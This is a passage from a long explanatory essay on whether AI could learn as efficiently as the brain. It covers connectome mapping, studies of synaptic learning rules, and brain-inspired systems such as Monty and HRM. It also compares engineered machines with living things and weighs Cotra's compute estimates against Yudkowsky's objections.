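Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but they still can't simulate the whole animal, only particular behaviours such as crawling. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring diagram suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

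The fly maps have similar gaps. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, any odour activated 68% of the neurons that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To fix this, they had to reduce the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of what the map implied. The software had also labelled a neuron that quiets these cells as one that excites them. Errors like these are easy to find in a fly because earlier experiments have established the right answer, but they would be much harder to notice in a human cortex.

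A map also shows the connections at one moment, after most of the learning has happened. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so no one can map the same brain before and after it learns something. But researchers can still learn something about learning from a single map. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that when one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite, the two were nearly the same size. Both synapses had received the same signals, so their similar sizes suggest that a synapse's strength depends closely on its history of activity.

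But clues like this can fit several learning rules. The MICrONS researchers found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to be connected, which is what Hebb's rule would produce. They then trained an artificial network on a simple task with standard AI methods, and it developed a similar pattern.

### A test on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the design behind the chip in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had made the simulation by photographing the chip and tracing its 3,510 transistors, much as researchers make a connectome. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

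Jonas and Kording had a perfect map of the chip and could record every transistor. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose removal stopped only one of the games. These transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors that were active together and for patterns in the chip's overall activity. The results looked like those in neuroscience papers, but didn't show how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the answer.

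The test is a little unfair, since neuroscientists usually design experiments around a hypothesis, three games are a narrow range of behaviour, and a processor doesn't learn. Still, it helps distinguish copying a brain from understanding one, two goals that supporters of brain mapping often combine. The enthusiasts' map was good enough to run the games, so a sufficiently detailed brain map could in principle let someone copy a brain without understanding it. But such a copy would have to simulate the brain's parts, so it wouldn't bring the compute savings that Byrnes expects from understanding the algorithm.

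### Watching synapses change

In general terms, a learning rule has this form:

change in strength = f(sender's activity, receiver's activity, nearby synapses, teaching signals)

To work out the function f, researchers need to record everything in the brackets while an animal learns, and measure the same synapse before and after. They can do part of this with microscopes that image the inside of living tissue. In 2022 William Dempsey and colleagues imaged synapses in young zebrafish before and after the fish learned to associate a light with heat. The fish gained synapses in one region and lost them in another, while the synapses that remained changed little in strength.

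William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama came closer to finding a learning rule in 2025. They recorded signals arriving at individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning to press a lever, along with the receiving neuron's activity, and followed the same synapses over days. Synapses on the dendrites near the brain's surface grew stronger if they were active at the same time as their neighbours. Synapses on the dendrites near the cell body grew stronger if they were active when the neuron fired. So the synapses on one neuron followed at least two rules, both of which depended on events close to the synapse.

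That is progress towards f, but the experiment covered a tiny sample of synapses and one simple skill. Neither rule solves the credit-assignment problem. To find out how the brain solves it, researchers would also have to record the teaching signals. Hormones and other modulating chemicals are still especially hard to measure.

Researchers already know one of the fly's learning rules fairly well. When a smell comes with a punishment, dopamine weakens the synapses that would make the fly approach that smell. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to their simulation, and the simulated fly learned to turn away from a smell it had previously approached. Researchers discovered the rule through experiments on living flies, not from the connectome, though the connectome shows which synapses the rule can act on.

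Cheaper maps could help by letting laboratories routinely compare trained and untrained animals. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took FlyWire's images, wants to use the $19 million project that The Transmitter describes to make smaller maps for researchers who lack the equipment. PRISM can also label some of the proteins at each synapse, which may reveal more about the synapse's state than its size does.

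### Byrnes's neuroscience overhang

If the brain's algorithm depends on many such details, finding all of them could take decades. Byrnes expects it to go much faster. He argues that once researchers understand roughly how the brain figures things out, they will have a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on the details. Anyone who got stuck while building a brain-like AI could look up how the brain solves the problem. This is one reason he expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will take little additional research.

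The microprocessor test gives him some support. Someone who already knew what an adder was could quickly find one in the transistor map, and would understand the recordings that had been baffling. Something similar has happened in neuroscience. In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired at an unexpected drop of juice. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and went quiet if the juice failed to arrive. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski explained years of these recordings by recognising the pattern as the error signal in temporal-difference learning, a method that AI researchers had developed in the 1980s.

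But in that case the idea came from AI, and neuroscience mostly confirmed it. Almost 30 years later, researchers still disagree about what dopamine neurons do. The overhang can also help only if the papers contain the missing details. Most report what was easiest to measure, which rarely includes changes at identified synapses. If the cortex relies on a teaching signal that nobody has recorded, researchers could use a correct theory to choose the next experiment, but they would still have to do it. We also can't infer from the overhang how soon someone will find the broad outline.

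AI is already helping people use this literature faster. A person would need about 26 working years to read 100,000 papers of 7,500 words each, while a large team of AI agents could read them in days. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave neuroscientists and language models pairs of summaries, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%. Current models are far stronger and can also write a candidate learning rule as code and test it on a network within hours. If the existing papers are enough to reveal the algorithm, AI may find it before anyone has mapped a whole mouse brain.

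AI also speeds up mapping. *5 amazing visuals* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how it helped experts trace the male fly's neurons and sort them into almost 11,700 types. If each neuron took as much human labour as in the male fly, a mouse brain would take more than 18,000 years of work, so mammal maps depend on software that needs much less correction. Experiments on learning are harder to speed up, because mice need days to learn a task however fast the analysis runs, and each microscope can image only one small patch of brain at a time. AI can help laboratories choose better experiments and run more of them in parallel, but if the brain's learning rule can't be found in existing data, progress will be limited by how fast animals learn and how much of the brain microscopes can record.

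## What have brain-inspired AI projects achieved?

Engineers borrowed from neuroscience long before anyone could map a brain. Some took loose ideas and built them in whatever way suited their machines, and those ideas are now part of nearly every AI system. Others tried to copy how particular circuits are organised, and the results have mostly worked on narrow tasks. Still others simulated brain tissue in biological detail, which has contributed to brain science but not to competitive AI.

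### Ideas that AI kept

Zador and colleagues trace AI's major advances to neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a switch that turns on when its inputs pass a threshold. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a machine that learned how much weight to give each input.

Around the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that each respond to a line at a certain angle in one small part of the visual field. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network whose neurons also took input only from small patches, and in 1989 Yann LeCun trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten zip codes. Such networks, called convolutional networks, need very few weights. If an image has 224 × 224 pixels and the next layer has one neuron per pixel, connecting every neuron to every pixel takes 2.5 billion weights.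 Connecting each neuron to only a 5 × 5 patch takes 1.25 million, and having all the neurons share one set of weights reduces that to 25. The idea of using small patches came from the brain, but the idea of sharing weights, which reduces their number by a larger factor, did not.

In 2020 a Google team tested vision transformers, which have much less brain-inspired structure built in than convolutional networks. They did worse than those networks after training on about a million pictures, but better after 300 million. So the structure borrowed from the brain reduced the amount of data needed, but developers with enough data and compute could do without it.

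Reinforcement learning owes more to animal behaviour than to brain circuits. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin found that rats which already knew that a noise predicted a shock learned almost nothing about a light that came on with the noise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn only when an outcome differs from what they expect. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this to predictions that change from moment to moment. When a program moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it corrects its estimate V of future reward:

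change in V(s) = α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here α sets the speed of learning, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The part in brackets is the error signal that researchers later recognised in dopamine neurons. AI research led to another finding in neuroscience in 2020, when Will Dabney and colleagues reported that some dopamine neurons in mice make more optimistic predictions than others. They had looked for this because an AI method published three years earlier worked that way.

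Replay has a similar history. Long-Ji Lin used it in learning programs in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings of replay in sleeping rats. DeepMind later called the replay in DQN biologically inspired, but engineers had already invented it.

### The transformer and the bitter lesson

Attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, has only a loose connection to neuroscience. Zador and colleagues also credit neuroscience with it, because the cortex gives more processing to relevant inputs, but the transformer's designers didn't copy it from a brain circuit. Attention became popular in machine translation in 2014 because it let programs look back at individual words. Earlier programs had to squeeze a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. In 2017 Google researchers built the transformer almost entirely from attention, partly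 because GPUs could then process all the words of a training text at once.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake programs built around researchers' own understanding of a problem. He drew this lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, where building in that understanding had helped at first.

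In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objected to building what people know into AI, and recommended building in only methods that can discover things for themselves. The cortical algorithm Byrnes expects would be such a method. The essay is therefore an argument against writing the brain's finished knowledge into a program by hand. Some people take it as an argument against brain-inspired AI in general, but it gives little reason not to look for the rule by which a brain acquires that knowledge.

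### Vicarious and Monty

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build software based on a theory of the cortex. Another co-founder, Dileep George, left to start Vicarious in 2010.

Vicarious became known for solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out programs. In 2017, George and colleagues at Vicarious published a model that represented a letter's outline separately from its surface and used its guesses about whole letters to separate overlapping ones. After training on a small number of clean letters, it solved about two-thirds of the puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a widely used service. They reported that a conventional network needed a training set 50,000 times as large. But Google had already published a conventional network that read the hardest reCAPTCHA puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. Vicarious showed a large gain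 in sample efficiency for reading letters, but never for general learning. It moved into industrial robots, and Alphabet bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million.

Numenta's early software proved useful for a narrow task, spotting unusual readings in streams of data. Hawkins then developed the Thousand Brains Theory, in which each small column of cortex learns its own models of whole objects by tracking where its input comes from as an eye or finger moves. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Numenta, built a system called Monty based on this theory. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects, such as mugs and forks.

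Monty's sensor covers only a small patch of an object at a time. While learning, Monty stores the direction, curvature and colour of the surface at each location in a three-dimensional model. To recognise an object, it moves the sensor around and keeps a score for each hypothesis about what the object is, which way it is turned and which part the sensor is on. It can also move the sensor straight to the place where its two best hypotheses differ most. If those are a mug and a soup can, for example, it checks for a handle.

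After seeing each object from 14 angles, Monty identified 98.6% of them in the orientations it had learned and 93.0% in new ones. It still identified 73.1% when Leadholm and colleagues added errors to its measurements and made every object the same blue. With a single view of each object, it got about 50% right, compared with 30% for a vision transformer that started from random settings. Monty could also learn objects one after another with little forgetting, while the transformer forgot earlier ones.

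Only a transformer that had already trained on 14 million pictures matched Monty's accuracy, and Leadholm and colleagues estimate that its training took 528 million times as many FLOP as Monty's. The transformer was shown 1.26 billion pictures (the 14 million pictures, 90 times each), while Monty had 1,078 views, which accounts for a factor of about 1.2 million. The remaining factor of 450 comes from Monty doing less arithmetic per view. But the earlier training also taught the transformer to sort photographs into more than 21,000 categories, and developers can reuse the trained model for many other tasks.

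Monty also had help that an infant doesn't get. Its designers wrote three-dimensional geometry into the program, and during training they gave it each object's identity and orientation. It saw one rigid object at a time, and the tests didn't include moving objects or learning without labels. The result is good evidence that built-in geometry and local learning reduce the data and compute needed for this task, but it provides little evidence about how the same approach would learn a language.

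Graz University of Technology and its partners developed another narrow system in 2026. 刘 (2026) reports in *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法* that it plans by simulating possible futures on an internal map, an idea from research on the hippocampus. The team tested it on navigation, finding its place in an abstract space, and building and dismantling block structures. They don't intend it to replace language models.

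### Did the brain-like structure cause the result?

A brain-inspired system may do well because of a component that has nothing to do with the brain. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a good test case because other researchers have analyzed its components.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, HRM, based on the brain's hierarchy of areas, their different speeds and the feedback between them. A fast network works on the details for several steps, then a slow network updates the overall plan, and the cycle repeats. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, HRM solved 40.3% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which are coloured grids with hidden rules. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high solved 34.5%.

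ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, then ran its own tests of HRM, described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of puzzles and 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When the testers replaced the fast and slow networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's. HRM's extra computation may explain part of that small difference.

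An outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in for another attempt, mattered much more. Allowing one revision during training added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Wang and colleagues could fairly credit the brain's feedback loops for this idea too, but an earlier AI design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop.

ARC Prize also found that HRM doesn't learn a new puzzle from a few examples the way a person does. It identifies each puzzle by a number and can solve only puzzles whose numbers appeared in its training data. That data included the example grids from the test puzzles, but not the answers. Trained on those grids alone, HRM still scored 31% on the public set.

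In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) dropped the biological reasoning behind HRM and used one small network with 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 87% on very hard Sudoku puzzles, where HRM had scored 55%. HRM traced errors back through only its last two steps, which Wang and colleagues defended partly as more brain-like, since brains seem unable to store long histories of activity and work back through them. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put a similar shortcut into the new model, its Sudoku accuracy fell to 56.5%, so the shortcut accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two models' Sudoku scores.

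The shortcut assumes that the network settles on a stable answer. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM often doesn't settle, and that it can fail a puzzle with only one empty cell.

Sapient Intelligence, the company behind HRM, has since applied the design to language. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a billion-parameter model for about $1,500. It did about as well as open models with two to seven billion parameters trained with 96 to 432 times as much compute. Training the HRM-Text model took 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of even the low estimate of a brain's lifetime compute. However, the model knows far less than a person and was trained on 300 times as many tokens as a child hears.

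Most of the gain didn't come from the brain-inspired structure. The table compares models with one billion parameters trained with equal compute.

| Model and training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that learns to predict questions and answers | 40.6% | 35.4% |
| Transformer that learns to predict only the answers | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| The same, but it can read each question in both directions | 53.2% | 48.4% |
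| HRM with both changes | 60.7% | 56.2% |

On both tests, about 60% of the improvement came from the two changes to training. A larger transformer trained with the same compute scored 56.7% on general knowledge, four points below the model with the brain-inspired structure. The training data included answers written by larger language models, and the comparison with other open models doesn't count the compute those larger models used. Still, the structure gave a consistent benefit. Nobody has yet tested it in a language model with more than a billion parameters.

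The company Pathway followed the brain more loosely in a successor to its Dragon Hatchling model. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". Unlike HRM, the model learns each new puzzle from the examples in its input. It solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at 0.07 cents each. A small OpenAI model scored slightly higher but cost about 11 times as much, at OpenAI's reduced prices. Pathway keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't test which parts of the design are responsible for the result.

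Systems built on language models now score much higher on the harder puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and that the top score was 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87% on the public leaderboard with agents that write and test programs, running an open language model on four GPUs. ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to how people learn, because a player must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 while keeping its own notes. These systems had far more training than HRM, so their scores show greater ability but not greater efficiency.

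### Simulating the brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer and mostly Swiss public money. He planned to simulate brain tissue using measurements of real neurons. In 2009 Markram told a TED audience that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 the team published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The human brain has 2.8 million times as many neurons. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity seen in living tissue, but the team hadn't built it to learn a task. Blue Brain ended in December 2024.

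In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's larger Human Brain Project as a ten-year flagship, with a planned budget of about a billion euros. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims. Mediators largely agreed with them, and in 2015 the project replaced its leadership and turned away from simulating a whole brain. It ended in 2023 after costing about 600 million euros. The money paid for detailed brain atlases, shared computing services, neuromorphic machines and personalised brain models, which doctors have been testing as a guide for epilepsy surgery. The project didn't produce a simulated human brain or a rival to mainstream AI.

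In 2012 Chris Eliasmith and colleagues presented Spaun, a less detailed simulation that did more. Its 2.5 million simulated neurons could recognise digits, remember lists and write answers with a simulated arm. But the researchers had calculated most of its connections in advance instead of letting it learn them, and simulating one second of its activity took hours.

These projects failed as AI because their simulations couldn't include the brain's learning rule, which nobody knew. That is only weak evidence against Byrnes's proposal, which is to find the rule and leave out most of the biology. Still, years of measurements and hundreds of millions of euros weren't enough to make the algorithm emerge from simulating the brain's parts.

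### Too little money, or a missing part?

Supporters of brain-inspired AI reply that their projects have had far less compute and money. Zador and colleagues point out that nearly all of the hundreds of billions of dollars now spent on AI each year goes to transformers. The history of convolutional networks shows that researchers can overlook a good method until it has enough compute and data. Banks used these networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but most researchers preferred other methods until 2012, when faster chips and a million labelled photographs let a convolutional network win the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

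But mainstream methods didn't need huge budgets to show their promise. The 2012 ImageNet winner trained for less than a week on two gaming GPUs. The larger of the original transformers trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the best previous translation systems. Vicarious and the Human Brain Project had far more money than such experiments cost, although the Human Brain Project spent most of its budget on neuroscience and medicine. Lack of money is a good explanation for why no brain-inspired system rivals the largest language models, but a weaker one for why none has clearly beaten a transformer trained with equal compute on a broad range of tasks. HRM-Text is a promising exception at small scale.

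Byrnes replies instead that a brain-like system may do nothing impressive until nearly all of its parts are in place. If so, past failures are weak evidence about how close anyone is to building one, but supporters also can't cite partial successes such as Monty or HRM as signs of progress.

Convolution, temporal-difference learning and replay were each useful in AI without the rest of the brain, which doesn't fit well with the view that the brain's mechanisms work only in combination. However, engineers drop ideas that don't help right away, so any mechanism that needs the others would be missing from the list of successes.

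A record of failed projects could count against Byrnes's reply only if the reply's supporters committed in advance to a test. They could list the parts they think the algorithm needs and name a task on which a system with all of them should beat ordinary networks given the same data and compute. If several teams then built such a system and saw no gain, and supporters responded each time by adding another part to the list, the reply would no longer be convincing. No one has run such a test on a complete design. Numenta's change of theory is at most a mild example of changing the requirements, because scientists normally revise their theories when they learn more.

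A faithful model of a small brain would be a stricter test. If the model learned as the living animal does, but its learning rule had no advantage over backpropagation on larger problems, it would be hard to attribute that result to a missing part. Researchers could begin with the fly, whose wiring they have already mapped. But flies have no cortex, so Byrnes could reasonably answer that the important part was still missing, and the test would have to wait for a model of a mouse brain.

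## How have engineered machines compared with living things elsewhere?

Engineers have been building counterparts to wings, muscles and eyes for much longer than counterparts to brains. Forecasters can use those earlier efforts as a reference class, or set of similar past cases, for AI. AI as efficient as the brain may be close if engineers usually match or beat living things soon after a technology first works, and far off if they usually lag for a century. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* sets out a plan to collect such cases. The more similar the results are across different problems, the more strongly AI Impacts' researchers would expect AI to fit the same pattern.

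### Flight

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with a range of aircraft. One measure is the energy each needs to carry a kilogram of its own weight one kilometre. By the middle estimates, a wandering albatross needs about 450 joules, a Boeing 747-400 about 1,600 and a monarch butterfly about 4,800.

Engineers took decades to narrow the albatross's lead in efficiency. The albatross is about 50 times as efficient as the Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 and 13 times as efficient as the Vickers Vimy, which crossed the Atlantic in 1919. It is about six times as efficient as the P-51 Mustang, a fighter of the 1940s, and less than four times as efficient as the 747-400, which entered service in 1989. Aircraft designers also cared about speed, range and safety, so they might have closed the gap sooner if they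 had aimed only at saving energy.

Comparing distance flown per joule gives a very different result. On one kilojoule, a monarch butterfly can fly at least 100 kilometres, while a 747 moves about two millimetres. The best machine in the original study was a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel, and the butterfly still went 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per joule. This measure ignores weight, so it favours small fliers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote that "Evolution mostly won" when summing up the results in *Flights of wonder*.

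In October 2022 AI Impacts added the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S to its comparison, which made the best machine 50 times as efficient as the albatross at carrying weight. That lead depends on leaving out the energy a flyer collects on the way, which AI Impacts did because albatrosses also get free energy from the wind. *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the distance of a 56,000-kilometre flight by the energy in a single battery charge. The aircraft recharged from the sun during the flight, which lasted about 1,500 hours, or 62 days. If it emptied its batteries once a night, it used 62 times as much energy, or about 560 joules per kilogram-kilometre. That is roughly level with the albatross, even without counting the sunlight that drove the motors by day.

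### Other devices

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who helped Cotra with the 2020 report on biological anchors, compared a wider range of devices, mostly by how much energy or mass each needs for a given level of performance. A dialysis machine, for example, uses about 170 watts averaged over the week, while he guessed that the kidneys use about half a watt. He concluded that machines are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that the cost of making them differs by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. The table combines some of his figures with others and gives two measures for each kind of device.

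| Devices | Measure | Result | Date of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross and airliner | Energy per kilogram-kilometre | Albatross 2 to 8 times better | 1989 |
| Albatross and airliner | Cruising speed | Airliner more than 10 times faster | 1989 |
| Plants and solar panels | Share of sunlight stored as fuel | Panels about 10 times better | 2011 |
| Plants and solar panels | Time to repay the cost of construction | Plants about 8,000 times better | About 2018 |
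| Muscles and electric motors | Share of energy turned into movement | Motors about 4 times better | 2010s |
| Human arm and robot arm | Weight lifted, relative to the arm's own | Human arm 20 times better | 2008 |
| Eyes and cameras | Speed and precision for a given power | Eyes 1,000 to 10,000 times better | 2003 |
| Eyes and cameras | Number of light detectors | Phone cameras have about twice as many | 2022 |
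| DNA and memory cards | Bits per unit of volume | DNA about 25,000 times better | 2025 |
| DNA and memory cards | Reading speed | Cards about 400,000 times faster | 2025 |

Several of these ratios would change a lot with small changes in method. Robert Blankenship and colleagues estimated in 2011 that solar panels that use their electricity to split water store about 10% of the sunlight's energy as fuel, compared with about 1% for most crops. Christiano estimated that a panel takes 4,000 days to generate the energy equivalent of its price, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day. But the price also includes wages and profits. A panel generates the energy used to make it in about a year, which would reduce the plants' lead to about 700-fold.

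Motors turn about 90% of their electricity into movement, compared with about 20% of food energy for muscle, but power stations usually lose some energy generating that electricity. In Christiano's comparison, the camera sensor used about 10 times as much power as an eye, responded 10 times more slowly and was 100 times less precise. He multiplied these factors together, then reduced the result a little because he thought it overstated the eye's advantage.

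The storage comparison also depends on what we measure. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the storage element of a two-terabyte microSD card measures 0.6 millimetres per side and holds 17.6 trillion bits. DNA stores two bits in roughly a cubic nanometre, which makes it about 25,000 times denser than the storage element and nearly 20 million times denser than the whole card. But the card is faster. It can read 800 million bits per second, while a bacterium copies its DNA at about 2,000 bits per second, although a cell can run several copying machines at once.

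### Which measure matches compute per unit of ability?

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that planes solidly beat birds if the economically important measure is travel time from New York to London. A plane can also carry hundreds of passengers, but a bird builds, repairs and refuels itself. Each is better at what its design had to achieve, so a ratio between them means little unless the device's purpose is specified.

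The efficiency argument is about how much compute a machine needs for a given level of ability, and no measure in the table corresponds closely to that. Energy per kilogram-kilometre depends on the physical device. Its nearest equivalent in computing is energy per operation, which doesn't measure how many operations a task takes. Construction cost is a little like training compute, but a factory has to build each aeroplane separately, whereas a developer can copy a trained model almost for free.

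A better comparison would be between two methods for the same calculation. Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues made one in 2017 using the fruit fly's sense of smell, which gives similar smells similar patterns of activity. Computer scientists find similar items in a database with a related method that combines all the inputs using random weights, whereas a neuron in the fly samples only a few of about 50 inputs. Copying the fly's sampling reduced the arithmetic about 20-fold with almost no loss of accuracy. So a brain can contain a more efficient algorithm than the standard one, and programmers could run this one on ordinary computers once they understood it. But the saving applied to only one step of a simple search, a much narrower task than those general intelligence requires.

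Cotra tried to compare the abilities of machines and animals directly, and judged the StarCraft program AlphaStar about as sophisticated as a honeybee, whose brain uses about as much compute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander questioned what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at, since they do such different things.

### How Cotra used the comparison

Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the central estimate for the brain, then considered how much more or less a machine of equal ability would need. Judging by Christiano's devices, it would need 100 to 1,000 times more, but judging by the honeybee, it would need about the same. Cotra also guessed that a useful AI could do without many skills that people's ancestors needed, which would reduce the requirement about tenfold. Cotra weighed these by judgement, raised the central estimate to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and widened the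 range around it.

At the middle estimate of the brain's compute, the chips of late 2026 could run 30 million agents. A tenfold penalty would cut that to 3 million, and a penalty as large as Christiano's typical gap would cut it to between 30,000 and 300,000. With the larger penalty, a lifetime's learning would take 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much as xAI used to train Grok 4. A brain-like learner might still be more capable than present models, but it would save little or no compute.

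Applying a penalty from kidneys and cameras to AI assumes that the gap between engineered and living things is roughly the same across fields and over time. In flight the gap has changed over time, and Christiano himself thought that chips become about ten times more energy-efficient every five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades ago. That comparison depends on the measure, since Bell Laboratories' 1954 silicon cell already turned 6% of sunlight into electricity, a larger share than most crops store.

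### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary conversation with forecasters, Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy very differently. He argues that AI will use computation just as differently from the brain, and that comparing the amounts they use seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either turns computation into thought.

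In his view, AGI requires less compute as its builders learn more, and it becomes possible when the requirement drops to what the available hardware can supply. Biology can't show how fast that requirement is falling. In 1988 Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach his estimate for the brain of 10¹³ operations per second. They had passed it by 2002, but nobody knew how to turn that much computation into a mind. This counts against predicting a date from hardware alone, but not against Byrnes's view that researchers have had enough hardware for years and lack the algorithm.

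Yudkowsky also argues that evolution's designs differ enormously in quality. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the chemical fuel of cells, is more than 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. By contrast, he estimates that the brain's computation uses half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy, though Cannell disputes such figures. Human general intelligence is much newer than neurons, so Yudkowsky expects its software to be even less refined. He also says that neurons fire so slowly that the brain must do in parallel what a chip could do in sequence. Some problems take far fewer operations when solved in sequence, but he doesn't show that general intelligence is one of them. These arguments make it plausible that a program could need less compute than a brain, but they don't indicate how much less.

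Cotra partly answered this by treating the estimates as a rough upper bound, because by the time companies can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody may have taken it or found a cheaper one. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the forecast's largest error to its estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year but which was about 200% according to later data. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 65, so the mistake mattered more than the tenfold penalty taken from biology. Yudkowsky was also wrong when he suspected that scaled-up GPT models would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Their successors now prove famous conjectures, although developers have also changed their training methods.

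### Copying a principle or taking another route

Flight is the best precedent for Byrnes's hope of using the brain's learning principles without simulating its cells. Around 1799 George Cayley proposed separating lift, propulsion and control, which a bird combines in its flapping wings. The Wright brothers watched birds twist their wings to keep their balance and did the same with cables, without copying the feathers. They could also test about 200 small wings in a wind tunnel, because a wing produces lift on its own. If the brain's parts do nothing impressive until nearly all are in place, as Byrnes suspects, researchers have no similar way to test each part separately.

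Engineers also had more to learn from animals after they found the main principle of flight. *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025) reviews features that could still improve aircraft, such as tiny grooves on feathers that reduce drag. By analogy, the first brain-like AI might work but be far less efficient than a brain.

Inventors built solar panels with silicon and electric motors with magnets, and did not need to know how leaves or muscles work. LLMs may be similar, since they have reached expert level in mathematics but don't learn the way a brain does. If so, engineers could match human abilities without ever finding the brain's algorithm, and their machines would have their own strengths and drawbacks.

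Understanding a natural method doesn't always make it practical to use. Scientists have known the structure of DNA since 1953, and George Church's laboratory stored a whole book in it in 2012. But writing DNA is slow and expensive, so computers still store data on chips and disks. An algorithm taken from the brain should be easier to adopt than DNA storage, because a programmer needs no new material to run it. That advantage would shrink if the algorithm relied on sparse connections, which GPUs handle badly.

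### How much can so small a sample show?

AI Impacts calls its flight results weak evidence, because it studied few cases and none of the flyers evolved or was designed solely to save energy. Its researchers picked the cases informally and admit that their reasons for including some of the planes are "now obscure". Christiano notes that a machine 100 times less efficient than an organ is often useless as a replacement, so nobody tries to build it. His sample may therefore leave out many of the largest gaps, which would make the gaps look more consistent than they are. His estimate that machines are about 100 times worse at locomotion is based on little more than a few notes about drones and robot arms.

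Even a reliable average would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Cotra said in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that the report's estimates of training compute span about 22 orders of magnitude, while Christiano's gap covers two or three. The device comparisons give good reason to consider that a machine might need 1,000 times more compute than a brain, or less than a brain, but little reason to prefer any number in between. To justify choosing one, researchers would have to pick a measure in advance and follow it in many technologies from the year each first worked. AI Impacts' figures allow this for flight, but a single technology can't show how long engineers usually take.

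## Would brain-level efficiency arrive suddenly or gradually?

If the brain uses a far more efficient learning method and researchers eventually find it, the effect on the world would depend on how quickly the gain arrived. A single discovery could make existing hardware far more capable before governments or rival companies had time to prepare. If the same gain came in small steps over ten years, each step would look much like the progress people are used to.

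### Byrnes's case for a jump

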